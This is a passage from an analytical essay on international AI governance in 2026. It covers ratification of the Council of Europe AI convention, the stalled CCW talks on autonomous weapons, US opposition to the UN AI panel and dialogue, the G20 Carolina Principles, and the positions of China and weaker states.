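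The European Union ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but it is not a member state of the Council of Europe and counts as only one of the five ratifications required. In mid-2026, the Dutch treaty database still listed no ratification by Canada, Israel, Japan, Georgia or Iceland (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Four more ratifications would have been needed by the end of August for the convention to be in force at the start of December, so it appears not to be in force as of December 2026.

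Sovereignty costs don't explain this slow progress well. The treaty delegates almost nothing, exempts security and allows an easy exit, so governments that have already signed should give up little by ratifying it. Low benefits may be a better explanation, since busy parliaments have little reason to hurry over a treaty that mostly restates existing duties. Two years is also not unusually long for ratification.

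### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so in practice each has a veto. They have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade.

The experts' mandate changed slowly. In 2021 it was to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 it became to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025), which left open whether the instrument would be binding. By September 2026, 76 states supported negotiating a binding instrument. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, about 55% of its membership, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026).

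The expert group finished its report that month, but only after late changes to the text, which had no legal force. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), an account of a Washington Post investigation, reports that the United States and Russia forced out several safeguards, including a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), adds that the two countries removed language requiring systems to work predictably and reliably, and a reference to ethical considerations. Each country brought about ten lawyers to a closed session, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits.

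At the review conference in November, most states wanted to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a smaller group wanted it within a year. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the Guardian, names Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as the smaller group's leaders. The United States, Russia and Israel, which are large arms producers, opposed legally binding rules, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026).

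*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the final days. Løvold campaigns for a treaty, and his tone shows it, but the successive drafts support his case fairly well.

| Stage | Proposed task | Would the result bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 | Yes |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely specifying and codifying existing law | Yes, but with few new rules |
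| Friday night | Produce an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, presumed to be a protocol | Probably |
| Later that night | Produce an instrument with binding and non-binding elements | In part |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions | Left open |
| About 3:30 on Saturday | Elaborate an instrument | Left open |

The conference adopted the last version on 21 November. Its president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that work on the instrument should take place over the next two years (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). He confirmed that some countries had rejected the word "negotiate". Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, blames Russia for the failure to open formal negotiations. Since the 2021 mandate, states have moved from elaborating "possible measures"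 to "an instrument", which is some progress for five years. But the parties must still agree by consensus on what the instrument contains and whether it binds them.

### Authority, military advantage or industry

Both cases fit the broad prediction that governments protect their authority most on matters of security. The Council of Europe convention exempts security and defence, and the autonomous weapons talks, which are almost entirely about those matters, have not produced a treaty. But a theory based on military advantage predicts the same outcomes, since governments value the weapons themselves as well as control over them.

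The two sets of talks also had different participants and rules. Russia left the Council of Europe in 2022, and neither Russia nor China helped to negotiate the AI convention. Both had a veto in Geneva, where the CCW decides by consensus. If the CCW had decided by simple majority, the 70 parties that supported negotiations could have started them. The outcomes therefore differed partly because it is hard to get 128 states to agree, although sovereignty is one reason why states insist on consensus.

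The concessions in Geneva are a better test. By two in the morning, the majority had stopped insisting on a binding result, and Russia would have kept its veto over everything that followed. It would have given up almost no legal authority by accepting that text, but it objected, reportedly to the word "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". This suggests that Moscow objected to the likely content of the rules, or to any process that might lead to them, more than to the powers of an international body. The reason may also have been procedural, since Løvold reports that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow that would allow negotiations of any kind.

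Each CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it, so Russia could have let the others write one and stayed out. If it had cared only about its own legal freedom, or about gaining an advantage over rivals who accepted limits, it had little reason to block a protocol. Blocking makes more sense if a state expects the rules to affect outsiders too, by changing what other governments and the public regard as acceptable. Guzman and Meyer described a similar effect, in which non-binding rulings can draw reluctant states along. A policy analysis by South Korea's East Asia Institute, which 凤凰网 summarizes, points in this direction. It attributes the joint resistance to the Trump administration's scepticism about international oversight of AI and to Russian distrust of multilateral norms led by the West.

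For the United States, the most useful evidence is its own policy. A 2023 Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons contained several provisions similar to those that American diplomats helped to delete in September, including a requirement for human judgement. If American forces already had to follow such rules, a UN text containing them would have restricted those forces little further, and the objection looks like one about who makes the rules. However, President Trump had ordered a revision of the directive in June 2026, and the government had not published the new version by late September. It may have wanted to avoid an international commitment before relaxing its own standard. The sovereignty explanation becomes stronger if the new directive keeps the requirement for human judgement, but military advantage is the simpler explanation if the directive drops it.

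Industry pressure is harder to establish. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, accused the blocking states of "acting in the interests of tech bosses and arms profiteers", The Straits Times reported. This may be partly true of the United States. It explains Russia's position less well, because the Russian state owns much of the arms industry and has little need of lobbyists to learn its interests. Industry pressure is a more convincing explanation for the private-company clause in the Council of Europe's convention, because that dispute was directly about regulating firms.

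### Would narrower agreements be easier?

Some lawyers think general AI treaties are the wrong place to start. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (May 2026) recommends separate agreements on specific problems. It draws on theories of rational institutional design, which hold that states shape institutions to fit the cooperation problem they face. A narrow subject leaves less to bargain over, and governments can reuse methods that have worked before. The essay uses armed conflict as its main example and describes autonomous weapons as especially suitable for international regulation.

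The opposite approach is a framework convention, in which states first agree on general duties and later add detailed protocols. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, prefer this for AI, but warn that many framework conventions have been ineffective. They recommend a hybrid that covers a wide range of issues and includes specific, enforceable obligations wherever states already agree. The Council of Europe's convention has the wide scope but lacks such obligations, although its preamble allows for further instruments. This design makes joining easy because it postpones most of the sovereignty costs, which each state can later accept or refuse. The CCW is itself a framework convention, and its talks on autonomous weapons show that adding protocols can stall for years.

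Narrow agreements do have lower contracting costs, but their subject matters more than the argument for them recognizes. If sovereignty costs are highest in security, as Bradley and Kelley argue, then a narrow treaty on weapons is easier to draft but harder for states to accept. Events in 2024 and 2026 fit this view better than the essay's optimistic one, since the general treaty reached signature and negotiations on the narrow one have not begun. But the general treaty reached signature by requiring very little and leaving out military AI, so this comparison overstates its success.

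Narrow security agreements sometimes succeed. The CCW's parties banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies had come to rely on them, and the INF Treaty worked once both superpowers wanted the missiles gone. Neither condition holds for autonomous weapons. Armed forces have already used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, and the governments with the most advanced systems do not want binding limits. A narrower agreement might begin with weapons that humanitarian law already forbids. Thöni distinguishes these from weapons that states may only regulate. States would give up the least by accepting a ban on them, because they have no right to use them now. But the mandate states adopted in November doesn't mention prohibitions.

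## Voluntary UN bodies on AI and the American refusal

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two AI bodies that require much less of governments than a treaty on autonomous weapons would. Neither can inspect a data centre or issue a binding rule, yet the United States opposes both. Its opposition fits poorly with the theory of sovereignty costs, which suggests that a state should resist little when it gives up so little authority.

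### What the panel and the dialogue can do

The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set up a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Secretary-General proposes the experts and the Assembly appoints them for three years. They serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or affiliation. The panel's annual summary report on existing research into AI's opportunities, risks and impacts must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel may also write briefs on particular themes.

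The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and other interested groups together for at most two days a year. The resolution scheduled the first regular meeting for Geneva in 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Two co-chairs write a summary of each meeting, so delegates don't have to negotiate a common text.

Neither body can demand information from a state or a company, or rule on whether a government has kept its commitments. They have no budget of their own and depend on existing UN resources and voluntary contributions. They also cannot work on military AI. Negotiators tightened this restriction during drafting. A June 2025 draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) only described the earlier UN agreement behind the two bodies as non-military. The United Nations draft of 17 July applied the limit to the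 bodies' own activities, and the Assembly kept that stricter wording.

The dialogue scores {-,-,-} on Abbott and Snidal's scale. The panel might score {-,-,d} if reviewing published research counts as gathering information. Either way, states give up about as little sovereignty to these bodies as they could to any international institution.

One clause requires the co-chairs of the 2027 dialogue to consult governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The results will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that first called for the two bodies. At that review, the Assembly may also decide whether to continue the bodies' mandates.

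### Consensus in August, a vote in February

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025, though the United States could have demanded one. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that the United States demanded a vote the same day on a routine text about UN cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it.

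Washington had changed its approach by 12 February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts. It requested a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay also voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because it objected to the expert Russia had nominated. The American representative began her objection "With sovereignty in mind" and called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She urged the UN to return to its "core missions" and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea joined an EU statement welcoming the panel.

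IISD, which reports on UN negotiations, counted two American nominees among the panel's experts, so the United States was represented. The panel reports on AI for all UN members, however they voted, so any sovereignty cost was the same for the United States as for the 117 states in favour. The vote makes more sense as a public signal about what Washington would accept later than as a way to avoid that cost.

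### The American position, 2025 to 2026

The administration had taken a similar position at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Vice President JD Vance warned against paralysing the technology with regulation, and the United States declined to sign the summit's statement (Stan 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*).

In June 2026 American officials offered an alternative at a meeting of Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on technology supply chains. Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg contrasted "digital sovereignty", a country's attempt to control every layer of its technology, with "innovation sovereignty", which he defined as the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs. According to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), Deputy Secretary Christopher Landau told the same meeting that "we must dispel the myth of AI global governance" developing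 at the UN and in a Chinese-backed organization. Helberg's phrase has little to do with sovereignty in Abbott and Snidal's sense, because a country could have plenty of innovation sovereignty and still rely on American suppliers for its chips and models.

The United States then turned to the G20, the group of large economies it chaired in 2026. Before a ministerial meeting in North Carolina, a White House official said that Washington would press members not to set up new regulatory organizations for AI, according to *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026), a Reuters report published by Geo News. All members, including China and Russia, endorsed the resulting principles on 2 September. The principles call on governments to avoid new regulatory bodies, according to *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026), a Bloomberg report published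 by The Star.

The G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) are milder than that and contain no explicit ban on new institutions. They favour existing sector-specific rules "where appropriate" and reserve new regulation for gaps in existing law. They ask members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies" but allow international discussions. Washington either failed to get the ban or decided not to insist on it. The principles are not binding, and leaders are due to adopt them when they meet on 14 and 15 December, according to Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026).

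President Trump used harsher language. On 22 September he told the General Assembly that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reported. He compared AI safety advocates' warnings to those about climate change, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). On 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he conceded that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but opposed "any form of globalist regulation", Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reported.

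### What Washington has accepted

The same government has agreed to several other arrangements on AI safety. On 29 September, a week after his UN speech, Trump signed a voluntary accord with AI companies. Six of them have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Also in September, the United States and China agreed to open a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two presidents had agreed on keeping humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human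 control of military SI* (2026).

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November, but the United States and China did not. The signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

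| Arrangement | What it involves | American response | Who could make it stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and dialogue | Annual report and meeting | Opposed since February 2026 | A majority of the General Assembly |
| Carolina Principles | Non-binding guidelines | Proposed them | G20 members, by consensus |
| Accord with companies | Safety teams and auditors | Agreed | The White House and the companies |
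| Dialogue with China | Talks and incident reports | Agreed | The two governments |
| Paris Call | Testing and incident alerts | Did not sign | The signatories, for themselves |

The arrangements the United States accepted are not obviously weaker than the ones it turned down. An outside audit will burden an AI company more than an annual UN report. But the United States has a say in any change to the arrangements it accepted, whereas the February vote showed that other states can outvote it in the Assembly. Although the Assembly cannot bind the United States to a treaty, it can extend the panel's mandate or start negotiations over American objections. The Paris Call fits this pattern less well, because its signatories could not have imposed stricter terms on a country that disagreed.

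### Four explanations for the refusal

Washington may object less to the panel than to what it could become. The panel summarizes research, so the American complaint in February that the UN was trying to "regulate or stifle" AI makes more sense as a prediction than as a description. The clause on common understandings gives the prediction some support. So does a request that Secretary-General António Guterres made on 23 November 2026, only fifteen months after the Assembly created two purely advisory bodies. He asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The ozone agreements are a precedent for such a change, since they gained binding limits within two years.

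The timing counts against this explanation. The resolution that the United States let through in August 2025 already contained the clause on common understandings, and a government worried about hardening should have objected then. Guterres requested a framework months after the February vote, so his request cannot have caused the vote.

This explanation is also too flexible, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the panel has a one in ten chance of growing into a body that would leave the United States 6 units worse off, which is an expected loss of 0.6. If the panel's reports are worth only 0.5 to a country with plenty of its own experts, opposing the panel is rational, while a country that gains 2 from the reports should support it. But if the chance is one in twenty, the expected loss falls to 0.3 and the United States should support the panel too. Nobody knows the real chance, so an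 analyst can always choose one that fits the refusal, which makes the explanation circular again.

Rivalry with China is a better documented explanation. The American statement in February mentioned strategic competition, and Hürriyet Daily News reports that Trump has repeatedly warned that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China. Yet the panel cannot slow any American company, and it does not cover military AI. Washington has also negotiated directly with Beijing and endorsed the same G20 text despite the rivalry. Rivalry better explains Landau's hostility to the Chinese-backed organization and an American wish to keep other countries on American technology. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that competition from Chinese models had made keeping them on it more urgent.

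In 2026, Chatham House attributed the deadlock to both rivalry and industry interests. The United States can regulate its AI companies itself, so it has no incentive to restrain them through an international agreement, and China cannot open its models to outside inspection. Each country also fears that the other will reach superintelligence first. International institutions cannot break the deadlock because they lack enforcement powers and technical staff, and because regulators, whose budgets are far smaller than the companies', depend on the companies for information. Chatham House expects that durable rules may come only after a crisis, when governments lose more from inaction than from coordination.

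This persuasively explains why no enforceable agreement exists, but it explains less about why a government would oppose an unenforceable one. A report that synthesizes published research requires no access to model weights and costs companies almost nothing.

Other evidence suggests that the US government is not simply following its industry. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call, although their government did not. Xinhua reported that several American AI leaders had called for a coordinated slowdown shortly before Trump's September speech. In June the administration blocked foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models on security grounds, which cut the company off from paying customers.

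Industry interests explain the G20 campaign better than concern for sovereignty does. A government has reason to tell others which regulators to set up if it is protecting its exporters, but not if it is concerned only with its own authority. The Star reports that Washington has also used tariffs to press the EU to relax digital rules that the largest American technology companies oppose. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reports that at home the administration was still debating an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American stockbrokers, and had finalized a framework for reviewing some advanced models before release. David Sacks, an outside adviser to Trump, opposed a new regulator.

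The remaining possibility is that the administration opposes international bodies on principle. Trump's use of the word "globalist" and his comparison with climate change suggest this, and Chatham House lists American withdrawals from climate accords, human rights bodies and the World Health Organization. American diplomats also said the UN should return to its core mission when they objected to both the AI panel and the text on former Soviet republics. Neither AI companies nor competition with China was at stake in the second case.

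But the principle has exceptions. At the same meeting where the United States voted against the AI panel, the General Assembly appointed an American, Paul Hanna, to the UN's Joint Inspection Unit without a vote. That unit investigates the UN's own agencies, which may make it more acceptable to Washington. The administration also worked hard for a common text in the G20, a much smaller group in which it could not be outvoted. The record better fits a narrower description, that this government dislikes international bodies it cannot control, especially UN ones.

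Abbott and Snidal could call this a perceived sovereignty cost, but if so, the perception no longer matches the amount of authority that states transfer. The United States became more hostile after negotiators removed military AI and made the reports non-prescriptive. This suggests that weakening the panel further would not win American support unless the changes also gave the United States a veto.

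### China's case for equal sovereignty

China uses the language of sovereignty to argue for UN governance of AI. In a position paper submitted to a UN meeting on information technology in July 2026, it said that countries have the right to choose their own AI path and suppliers, and that nobody should force them to take sides. It also called for international rules and a global system for testing the cybersecurity risks of large AI models, according to *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (Tao and Sun, 2026), an article in the Chinese party-owned *Global Times*. At the G20 meeting in September, Vice Commerce Minister Jiang Chenghua backed the UN as the main channel for AI standards, as Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026) reported.

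These positions are compatible as long as the UN bodies have no intrusive powers. Each state has one vote in the Assembly, where China often aligns itself with the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, so it has less reason than the United States to fear being outvoted. It also gains a reputation for cooperation while giving up little. The proposed testing system would be harder for China to support if outside experts needed access to model weights to run the tests, because China would then face the same loss of secrecy that Chatham House believes it cannot accept.

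China has also built an institution outside the UN, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Tao and Sun report that 29 founding member countries signed the agreement creating it in Shanghai in July 2026. An organization founded by an agreement between states has a firmer legal basis than a panel that the Assembly created by resolution and may discontinue. But its powers may still be weak, since governments can sign a treaty to create a body that only organizes training and conferences. Agreements of this kind also usually need ratification, so the 29 signatures do not show that the organization has legal force or can make decisions that bind its members.

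### Institutions as protection for weaker states

A country can have full legal authority over AI but very little practical control of it. After Washington imposed export controls on 12 June barring foreigners from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the company abruptly suspended access worldwide. The restriction was temporary, but it affected close American allies, and European lawmakers renewed their calls for digital independence. These governments lost access because another government could cut it off, although no international body had taken any authority from them.

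An institution can give developing countries more freedom of action. Speaking for the Group of 77 and China in August 2025, Iraq's representative cited sovereignty as a reason to include developing countries fully in AI governance. Guterres argued that the panel's independent science would let all states engage "on an equal footing" whatever their technological capacity, Newsday reported. For instance, a health ministry without its own AI specialists could use the panel's report to question a supplier's safety claims instead of relying on the supplier, Washington or Beijing.

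Weaker states also have reason to want commitments from the leading powers early, because they will have less to bargain with once those powers are further ahead. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that ordinary promises may not be enough, because the gains from breaking them could outweigh the damage to America's reputation, and because its leaders and their aims may change. They focus mainly on the fears of American adversaries, but much of their reasoning also applies to small allies.

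Dependence can also discourage weaker states from seeking stricter rules. Chatham House observes that many developing countries prioritize access to chips, data and computing power over their own regulation, and that worry about access has made middle powers less interested in strict governance. A government that needs an American or Chinese supplier may vote for the panel, as most did, without pressing for anything stronger.

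The existing UN bodies would not have helped much in June in any case. The panel could have described the risks of relying on a foreign model, but neither it nor the dialogue could have restored access. Restoring access would have required an institution with some authority over American export decisions, which would have imposed real sovereignty costs on the United States.
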